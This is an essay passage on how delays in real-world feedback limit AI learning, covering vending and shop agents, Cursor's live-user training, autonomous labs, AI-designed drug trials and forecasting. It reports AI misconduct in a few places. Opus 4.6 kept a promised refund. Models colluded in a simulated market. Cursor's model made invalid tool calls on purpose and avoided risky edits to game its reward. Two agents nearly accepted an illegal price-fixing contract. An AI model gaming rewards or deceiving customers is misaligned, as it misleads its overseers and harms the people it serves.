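Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has set up similar jobs in a simulator and in the real world. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. It also has to deal with some dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A run takes about 2,000 turns, according to an Andon Labs slide published by the conference AI Engineer (2026). If each turn takes 15 seconds, the simulated year passes in a little over eight hours, about 1,000 times faster than real time.

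Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives final balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 finished a later run with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but this figure is hard to compare with the others because three models were operating competing machines. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year without competitors, nearly eight times as much as Opus 4.6.

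Some of the money came from behaviour that would harm a real business. Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a simulated customer for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money, and lost nothing as a result. A real customer might have told colleagues, disputed the payment or stopped buying. An agent that learned from this simulator would still need to trade with real customers to find out the consequences of cheating, and a damaged reputation can take months to reduce sales.

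In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. People restocked the shelves, and the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they had cost and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells for $15. Staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were entitled to the staff discount, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

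This last episode is the most relevant to calendar time. Claudius had real customers, received complaints immediately and could keep notes, but it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. The set-up did not update the model's parameters, so Claudius might have learned little even from a year of the same experience.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the shop improved in its second phase. Claudius moved to newer models and got better tools, including a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with negative margins largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had not trained a model for shopkeeping. Over about half a year, the people running the experiment did most of the learning and passed it on through instructions and tools.

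They also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent based on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient requests from Claudius about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. The two sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Self-play has a similar problem, since a copy is unlikely to object to a mistake it would make itself. When both agents were ready to accept a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a human member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

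In 2026 Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a larger shop in San Francisco, at $7,500 a month, and put a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000 and two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

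Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visiting reporter who said the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. He found the shop empty and thought it sold nothing useful. He also reported that its revenue was far below what the AI cost to run. A clerk said he was practically running the store himself while an AI kept a checklist. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a cheerful account of a café in Stockholm two weeks after another agent took over.

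We can't learn much from either case about how good the agents are as managers. New shops often lose money, new cafés attract curious customers, and Andon Labs has no identical shop with a human manager for comparison. Five simulated one-year runs take a couple of days. Five real shops running at the same time would take a year, and a second attempt using what was learned would take another year.

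### Learning from live users

An agent that already has customers can practise on the job. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, updates its coding model Composer from the reactions of the people who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. Users work with the current version of the model, and the editor records how they respond, for example whether they keep the code it wrote.
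2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters.
4. Automatic tests check that the new version has not become worse at anything important, since each update can damage old skills.
5. Cursor releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. At the speed Steinhardt assumed for human thought, each billion tokens is nearly four years of work. Cursor could complete 150 cycles in a month and 1,000 in about seven months. Learning from people can therefore be nearly as fast as learning the 16-hour coding task in simulation, where a round took four hours.

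The reported gains are modest. In a test of versions on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how many cycles the gains took. They say the signal is noisy and the method needs large batches, which rules it out for a product with few users.

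Cursor's main reason for using real people is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. But real feedback can also mislead. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model learned to make such requests deliberately when it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began to ask users more questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the problem when the rate of editing fell, and changed the reward.

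The cycle can be this short because most users respond within an hour. As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to be less frequent but more informative, because users will judge a finished result. Users can also easily reject a bad edit, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. A hospital or a bank could not expose its clients to every new version of a model so casually.

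### Breadth and depth

A popular assistant can collect a lot of experience with people. If a billion users each spend ten minutes a week with it, it gains 6e11 seconds of experience, or about 600 lifetimes, every week. That is about 31,000 lifetimes a year, more than the adjusted lifetime anchor allows for a brain-sized model.

But each user contributes only 8.7 hours in that year, about one working day. A personal assistant, a therapist or an account manager needs to know how someone's trust develops over months, and what to do after a quarrel. Ten-minute conversations with different people don't contain this information, however many there are. Observing a year-long working relationship takes a year, even if a million of them run in parallel.

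The table shows how the same billion users would supply experience for skills with different waits. It ignores update time and assumes that each round has to wait for the previous one.

| What the agent has to see | Wait for one round | Experience gathered in that time | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's reaction to an edit, with Cursor's cycle | 5 hours | 18 lifetimes | 1,750 |
| The end of a week-long complaint | 1 week | 600 lifetimes | 52 |
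| A new client's first three months | 3 months | 7,800 lifetimes | 4 |
| A year of working together | 1 year | 31,000 lifetimes | 1 |

Every row has ample experience per round, but later rows have fewer rounds. If learning to manage a long relationship takes ten rounds of trial and correction, it would take ten years at the pace in the last row.

Developers may be able to avoid much of this wait. Firms have years of emails, complaints and contracts that show how client relationships developed, and a model can read them in hours. But these records show how people treated one another, so the agent would still have to learn how clients respond to an AI. Like the long tasks Cotra discussed, the skill may also break down into short steps, such as apologising promptly, in which case developers would need only a few long relationships to check the result.

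### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, believe that such waits will hold AI back throughout the economy. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separates progress in methods, such as better language models, from progress in applications and from adoption. Better methods can arrive suddenly, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades.

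They argue that developing applications depends on learning by doing. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. Developers have to try a system in real use, see where it fails, improve it and try again. For complex work, developers may have to repeat this process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm, because firms differ and may refuse to share sensitive data. Where mistakes could do serious harm, safety also limits how much larger each trial can be than the last. Self-driving cars are their main example. New knowledge about people, such as which economic policy works, would require experiments on people, and they think societies should not let AI developers scale these up rapidly.

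They also warn against relying on tests that use past data. A tool from the health-records company Epic, built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected.

Adoption adds another delay, because people and firms have to change how they work. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings, jobs and training around it. The AI figures are two years old and predate most of today's agents, so the argument depends more on the comparison with electricity.

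Unlike electric motors, AI workers might require firms to redesign very little, because a capable agent could join through email and chat, as a remote employee does. A developer could place copies in 10,000 firms on the same day. Someone who changes employer every three years sees about a dozen organisations in a career, while the copies would see 10,000 in three months and could pool what they learned. Andon Labs' agents already do some of this work. According to Fortune (2026), the agent running its café posted job advertisements, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

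Suppose it takes three months in a firm to find out whether an agent does a job well. The 10,000 copies then gather 2,500 years of experience per round, or about 80 lifetimes. That answers the claim that tacit knowledge is too scattered to collect, at least for knowledge that firms share. The copies would also get 10,000 examples of how to settle into an unfamiliar organisation, which is the sort of varied practice Cotra thought fast learning would require. But they complete only four rounds a year, so if the developers need 20 rounds, the work takes five years, however many firms take part.

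The safety constraint that Narayanan and Kapoor describe then determines how soon the developers reach 10,000 copies. Suppose they start with ten and expand only after a three-month round goes well. If they expand tenfold each time, they reach 10,000 copies after nine months and a million after 15. If customers or regulators allow only a doubling, 10,000 copies take two and a half years and a million take more than four years.

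Pooling may also be harder than the reply assumes. If clients forbid the developer to train on their data, each copy learns only for its own firm. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its manager did. If ten thousand agents all agreed to illegal contracts, they would learn much the same lesson, and their customers would have good reason to withdraw them all at once.

The reply is therefore strongest where results come quickly, mistakes are easy to undo and customers share their data, as with Cursor. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a mistake can injure or ruin someone, or where firms guard what they know. For the many jobs in between, a developer could measure how long copies take to become useful at their first, hundredth and thousandth firms. If the time falls from three months to a few days, the copies are learning how to learn a workplace, and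 running many of them will greatly speed up adoption. If it stays at three months, each new firm will have to wait that long for a useful worker.

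## Experiments and decisions whose results come late

Three months is a short wait in medicine. A company that starts a large drug trial may not know for three or four years whether the drug works, and a school reform can take decades to show its full effects. These tasks have a large feedback delay, d, in the calendar-time formula.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, wrote the best-known statement of this problem in late 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, and he predicts that "not much" would happen the next day. Enthusiasts at the time expected such a machine to take over the world's idle computers within hours and learn to design proteins a few hours later. It would order the proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later the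 proteins would assemble themselves into a tiny machine that could build more advanced ones.

Kelly thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature and thinking hard, because much of the data needed does not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Simulations help, but researchers have to test them against real cells, which age at their own pace. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science but denies that the results could be instant. He doesn't estimate how long the remaining experiments would take.

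*Think Twice* (2013), a reply on another blog, argues that a more intelligent researcher needs less evidence. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight took place in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through one. In both cases, the idea was missing, so a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a weaker one learns from a thousand.

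The reply also lists four ways to speed up the experiments themselves: running them faster, getting more information out of each, running many at once, and choosing the most useful ones. One screening machine, for example, tests 1,536 compounds at a time and uses only 23 nanolitres of each. Running experiments in parallel raises N in the formula, getting more information from each lowers E, and choosing them well can lower R, the number of rounds. Of the four, only running experiments faster shortens the wait for a result.

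The evidence for running experiments in parallel is good, but the evidence for running them faster is much weaker. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell and run faster than it does, though it gives no example of one. It also cites the arrival of radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers within the six years of the Second World War, but Britain had radar stations and Germany had flown a jet before the war began. *Think Twice* concedes that researchers will still have to check their models with physical experiments. Its disagreement with Kelly is over how many of these experiments must be done one after another and how long each takes.

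### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between these two. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. They think 10 to 100 times faster than people and can direct laboratory robots or human assistants. He asks what would still hold them back, and names five things:

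- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and people react at their own pace
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- systems so chaotic that even a very intelligent forecaster could see only slightly further ahead
- laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone
- the laws of physics

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell cultures that replace some animal experiments.

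For biology, he guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He attributes more than half of the field's progress to about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

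Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views are consistent because experiments take a certain time and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times in sequence, which sets a minimum duration. The amount of parallel work then determines how much gets done in that time.

One weakness of the argument from missed opportunities is that it includes the neglected ideas that turned out to be right but not those that looked just as promising until an experiment ruled them out. Some of CRISPR's 25 years went into experiments that showed what it does in bacteria. Amodei says his predictions are guesses, and his company would profit from the future he describes.

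His figures limit how long a chain of experiments can be. Ten years has room for six successive 18-month studies, whereas a century has room for 66. If he is right, almost all of the coming century's progress in biology must be reachable through chains of about six such studies, or through much shorter ones.

### Breadth and depth

Suppose a medical team needs four 18-month studies and must know the result of each before designing the next. The work takes six years. A thousand laboratories could test a thousand designs at each stage and would probably find better ones, but they would still need six years.

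The team can save time by running the studies in parallel instead of in sequence. If each study can have only ten possible results, the team can start ten versions of the second study alongside the first, one for each possible result, together with 100 versions of the third and 1,000 of the fourth. After 18 months, it looks up which version of each study was relevant. This takes 1,111 studies instead of four, or over a million if each study has 100 possible results. It fails altogether if a study has a result that nobody anticipated, or if a later study needs a substance that an earlier one has yet to produce. The work required grows exponentially with the length of the chain, much as it did for the agents that had to guess their way through a long task.

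The usual shortcut is a proxy outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the late one. If a blood test after two months predicts the 18-month result, the four studies take eight months. The team can also run every study to its full length while starting the next ones. The fourth study then starts after six months and ends after 24, so the team has four confirmed results after two years instead of six.

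The blood test could give the wrong answer. The table assumes that it is right equally often at every stage, and that the team starts over whenever the full results show a mistake.

| Proxy is right at each stage | All four stages right | Average time to four confirmed results |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 66% | 3.0 years |
| 80% | 41% | 4.9 years |
| 70% | 24% | 8.3 years |

Below about 76%, the shortcut takes longer on average than waiting for the full result each time. A real team would do somewhat better, because it would keep the stages that held up. The team could also follow several chains at once, but if they all rely on the same misleading blood test, they are likely to fail together.

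### Laboratories that run themselves

Some of the delay in research comes from people rather than from the processes being studied, because experiments wait overnight, over weekends and for someone to analyse the data. Automated laboratories try to remove these waits.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes solid compounds from powders. For each target compound, models trained on published recipes propose up to five ways to make it. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and record how it scatters X-rays, which depends on its crystal structure. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the expected one. If less than half of the product is the target compound, another program uses the failed attempts to suggest new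 recipes.

A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. The original paper claimed 41 new materials out of 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of them was new. The software looked for evidence of the target without properly ruling out known compounds that could explain the same X-ray pattern. The predictions also gave each element its own fixed place in the crystal, but in real materials different elements often share places at random. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

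In 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* after reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand. It confirmed 36 successes out of 57 targets, with four more inconclusive, and explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The correction is therefore clearer about which materials the robots made than about whether they were discoveries. The experiments had taken 17 days, but the correction came more than two years after the paper. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that every such study state whether it reports a design, a finished material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

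The corrected results also show that A-Lab gained more from trying many compounds than from repeated attempts at the same one. Thirty of the 36 compounds came from recipes based on the literature, and only the other six came from learning from failed attempts. Slow reactions were the main obstacle in 11 of the 17 failures. The researchers obtained two more compounds by regrinding some of the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

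A newer version of the laboratory handles materials that air would spoil. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, let agents based on GPT-5 choose most of the experiments in a search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions, which could be useful in batteries. The laboratory made and tested 352 samples in 53 days. The robots prepared a sample in about 76 minutes, but each heating cycle took 21 hours, so even with instant decisions there was time for only about 60 cycles one after another. The two furnaces hold six samples each and could have heated roughly twice as many samples as the laboratory made in the 53 days.

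The agents' choices improved only a little. One of their first 75 samples met the target for purity and conductivity, compared with four of their last 75, a difference that could easily be chance. One agent noticed that a promising compound contained leftover ingredients and raised the temperature step by step, after which a close variant conducted about three times as well. In another case, the agents could not remove an impurity without losing the conductivity. They often explained results by the arrangement of atoms in the crystal, which the laboratory had no instrument to check.

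The largest of these projects shows how rounds can take far longer than the experiments in them. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model had to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. It tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost per gram from $698 to $422. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a larger count of more than 36,000.)

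Each mixture needs about 20 hours to react, so six rounds could in principle take five days, but they took six months. Between rounds, staff improved the way the robots handled liquids, ordered ingredients that the model had proposed, and switched to better DNA and cell extract. These changes, as well as the model, contributed to the 40% saving. In a calendar estimate, most of the six months belongs in u, the time between rounds, which better organisation could shorten.

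The project also relied on a proxy, because the robots tested mixtures in tiny wells, which get less oxygen than the test tubes used for the final comparison. Of the six best mixtures, the one that was cheapest in test tubes produced the least protein in the tiny wells. The team would have chosen a different mixture if it had relied on the small-scale results alone.

Some automated projects are narrow. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) report in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* that language-model agents used only 18 experiments to work out how temperature affects the growth of a thin film and find the best range, 650 to 690 °C. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) concludes that automation has not considerably changed the rate at which the field as a whole discovers and makes materials.

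### Calculating the result instead of waiting for it

If a computer can predict an experiment's result well enough, nobody has to wait for the experiment. The most successful example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Determining one shape in the laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold takes minutes to hours. DeepMind has published predictions for over 200 million proteins. Kelly's enthusiasts had expected a superintelligence to complete this step, among others, in an afternoon.

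The program learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century, so the slow work of collecting the data was already done. Knowing a protein's shape also leaves most medical questions unanswered, such as whether blocking the protein helps a patient. The rest of what enthusiasts predicted has not happened.

Predictions for new materials are less reliable. The software behind A-Lab's list treated a compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen as highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely. This error probably made a different compound look stable, which A-Lab tried and failed to make. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that such errors caused three of A-Lab's failures. Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new crystals, far more than anyone can check, and *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites a figure of 2% for the share of more than 50,000 computed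 materials that experimenters had made. This figure shows how far testing lags behind prediction, but it doesn't measure how often the calculations are wrong, because chemists have probably never tried to make most of the others.

Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of molecules, says in City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) that there are good models of atoms and proteins but not of people. Several companies nevertheless sell simulated drug trials, some of which take a month or less. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that in July 2026 one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its forecasts for several trials before the results were known. Five of the six trials with results so far went as it had predicted, including the failure of a Novartis drug for muscular dystrophy that investors had expected to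 succeed.

Forecasts are much better evidence than explanations made afterwards. But coin tosses would get at least five of the six trials right about one time in nine, so the record is still too short to show much.

### Proxy outcomes

The sixth forecast, which was wrong, concerned Novartis's drug pelacarsen. The drug lowers the blood level of lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol. People with high levels have more heart attacks, so the level was used as a proxy, and a drug that lowers it might be expected to prevent some heart attacks. In September 2026, KSL reports, Novartis said that the drug had not reduced the risk of major heart attacks or strokes in a late-stage trial. If the company had accepted the blood test as proof, it would have wrongly concluded years earlier that the drug prevented them.

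Economists have worked out when such a shortcut is safe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early measurements into one prediction:

1. Researchers take older records that contain both early and late outcomes, such as people's employment in their first year and a half and over the following years.
2. They estimate the average late outcome for people with each pattern of early outcomes. This prediction is the surrogate index.
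3. They run a new experiment, measure only the early outcomes, and calculate the index for everyone in it.
4. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups is their estimate of the long-term effect.

The estimate is right if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measurements, and if the link between early and late outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new experiment. Athey, Chetty and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years from the first year and a half of employment data, and more precisely than by waiting for all nine years of data.

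The method would fail for a training course whose main benefit is a certificate that employers start to value only after five years. It also needs records of people whose late outcomes are known, so someone must already have waited for those outcomes. For an effect that takes 30 years, those people started at least 30 years ago.

Cancer researchers often measure how long a tumour takes to grow instead of how long patients live. In 2008 the FDA, the American drug regulator, gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because in one trial it had roughly doubled the time before the disease got worse. Later trials found a smaller delay and no convincing evidence that patients lived longer, and the drug had serious side effects. By the time the FDA withdrew the approval for breast cancer in 2011, patients had had access for three years to a treatment that turned out not to be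 worth its risks.

A proxy is usually safest when researchers have checked it against the late outcome for several treatments that work in the same way. New kinds of treatment lack such checks, and they are where the time saved would matter most. Amodei thinks a reliable early measure of human ageing may be the most important requirement for slowing it, because ageing takes decades. Researchers can only confirm that such a measure works by following some people for a long time.

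### Stopping a trial early

A trial can also end early. An independent committee looks at the results at set times and stops the trial if the treatment is clearly working, clearly harmful or very unlikely to succeed. In 2015 a large American trial of lower blood-pressure targets stopped after a little over three years instead of the planned five, because patients with the lower target were having fewer heart attacks and deaths.

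Each early look at a trial's data adds to the risk of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% threshold will give a false positive one time in 20. With five evenly spaced looks at the same threshold, the rate rises to about one in seven. Trial designers therefore require much stronger evidence at early looks, so only large effects can stop a trial early. In a British leukaemia trial, an early look suggested that a fifth course of chemotherapy cut the risk of death by about half. The committee monitoring the trial let it continue, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

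Stopping a trial also ends the comparison, since doctors usually then offer the better treatment to everyone. Side effects that take years to appear may go unmeasured.

This is why a drug's strength matters so much for how long its trials take. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and were tested while the disease was spreading quickly, and regulators cleared them within nine months. If AI designs much stronger drugs, Amodei expects each to take about a year from start to finish.

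Larger treatment effects shorten trials less when the disease is slow. A trial of a drug with a larger effect needs fewer patients, so recruiting them takes less time, but if the outcome is lung function after a year, every patient still has to take the drug for a year.

### How fast drugs designed with AI are moving

Trials are now testing this on drugs that AI helped design. Of these, rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has the best-documented schedule. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, reports that it took 18 months to get from the choice of a biological target to a candidate ready for safety studies, compared with the usual three to four years.

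A trial of 71 patients came next, and Insilico announced the results in November 2024. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 62 millilitres less, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The phase III trial, the large study that regulators require, began dosing patients in September 2026, according to City News Service. It will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each and should run until the end of 2029.

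AI saved roughly one and a half to two and a half years at the beginning, but the last trial will take more than three. Each patient is treated for only one of those years. The rest is spent on recruiting patients at 47 hospitals, staggered starts and analysis, all of which better organisation could shorten. Even if recruitment, analysis and regulators took no time, the two treatment periods would still add up to 64 weeks.

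Other companies report similar patterns. MindRank (2026) got American permission for human trials of an obesity drug 19 months after starting the project, but took about four and a half years to reach phase III. Generate Biomedicines (2026) is testing an asthma antibody engineered with AI in two phase III trials at once. Running them in parallel adds breadth, but each trial measures asthma attacks over 52 weeks.

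AI could also save time by reducing the number of drugs that fail in trials. About 12% of the drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to KSL, and this share has changed little in decades. A 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, but only about 40% passed phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works. City News Service describes that phase II rate as no better than usual. More recently, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reported a phase II success rate of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the industry.

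If the newer figures hold up, such a company needs about 2.2 candidates in phase II for each one that passes, instead of 3.4. This saves a lot of money, but it saves time only if the company would otherwise have tested the candidates one after another. Both sets of figures are based on few drugs. Singh wrote in February 2026 that the FDA had not yet approved any AI-discovered drug, and Insilico's co-chief executive says that too few such drugs have completed late trials to show whether AI improves the odds.

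### Practising on the past

Developers can shorten the wait for feedback by having a model practise on past events. For example, they can ask for the probability that a central bank raised interest rates in a particular month, giving the model only information from before that month. Since the answer is already known, feedback takes seconds instead of months, and the model can answer thousands of questions a day.

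The reward usually comes from a scoring rule that makes honest probabilities the best strategy. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over many uncertain questions, a model that always answers 100% does worse than one whose forecasts reflect its uncertainty.

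In 2025 several groups showed that this works for short forecasts. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events, and on news headlines from before the outcome. The model's probabilities became more accurate, and it matched or beat o1, a much more expensive OpenAI model of the time. Chandak, Goel and colleagues, in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated questions automatically from news reports. Their 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched much larger commercial ones on events from May to August 2025. Both tests cover events that resolved within weeks or months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts over years.

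The main danger is leakage, in which knowledge from after the event reaches the model. If its training text includes newspapers from the following year, it may remember the answer instead of predicting it. A search tool can return an old web page that somebody has since updated. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. A model asked to judge, as of January 2020, whether a new virus in one Chinese city will spread around the world can guess that the question was included because the virus did spread. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that such problems make many reported results hard to trust.

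Developers can avoid much of this by using only events from after the model's training data ends, together with a fixed archive of older news. This is much harder for long forecasts. A model that practises ten-year forecasts with known results must know nothing about the past ten years, so developers would have to train it only on older text, which leaves out most of what people have written about recent science and technology.

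The past also contains few separate examples of long-run outcomes. The years since 1950 contain only seven complete decades that do not overlap. A developer can add more cases by following many companies or countries through each decade, but they often rise and fall together. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about general trends as

**n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

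independent ones. Ten thousand companies with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about ten. A model that trains on all of them can learn a great deal about how companies differ from one another, but very little about how often a financial crisis occurs.

Historical records also contain only the outcomes of decisions people actually made. A model can learn from them that firms that cut research spending tended to shrink, but not whether a particular firm would have done better without the cut, since firms often make such cuts because they are already in trouble. Past experiments in which researchers assigned treatments at random avoid this problem. Finished clinical trials are therefore better practice material for medical decisions than hospital records, though they cover only the treatments that somebody chose to test.
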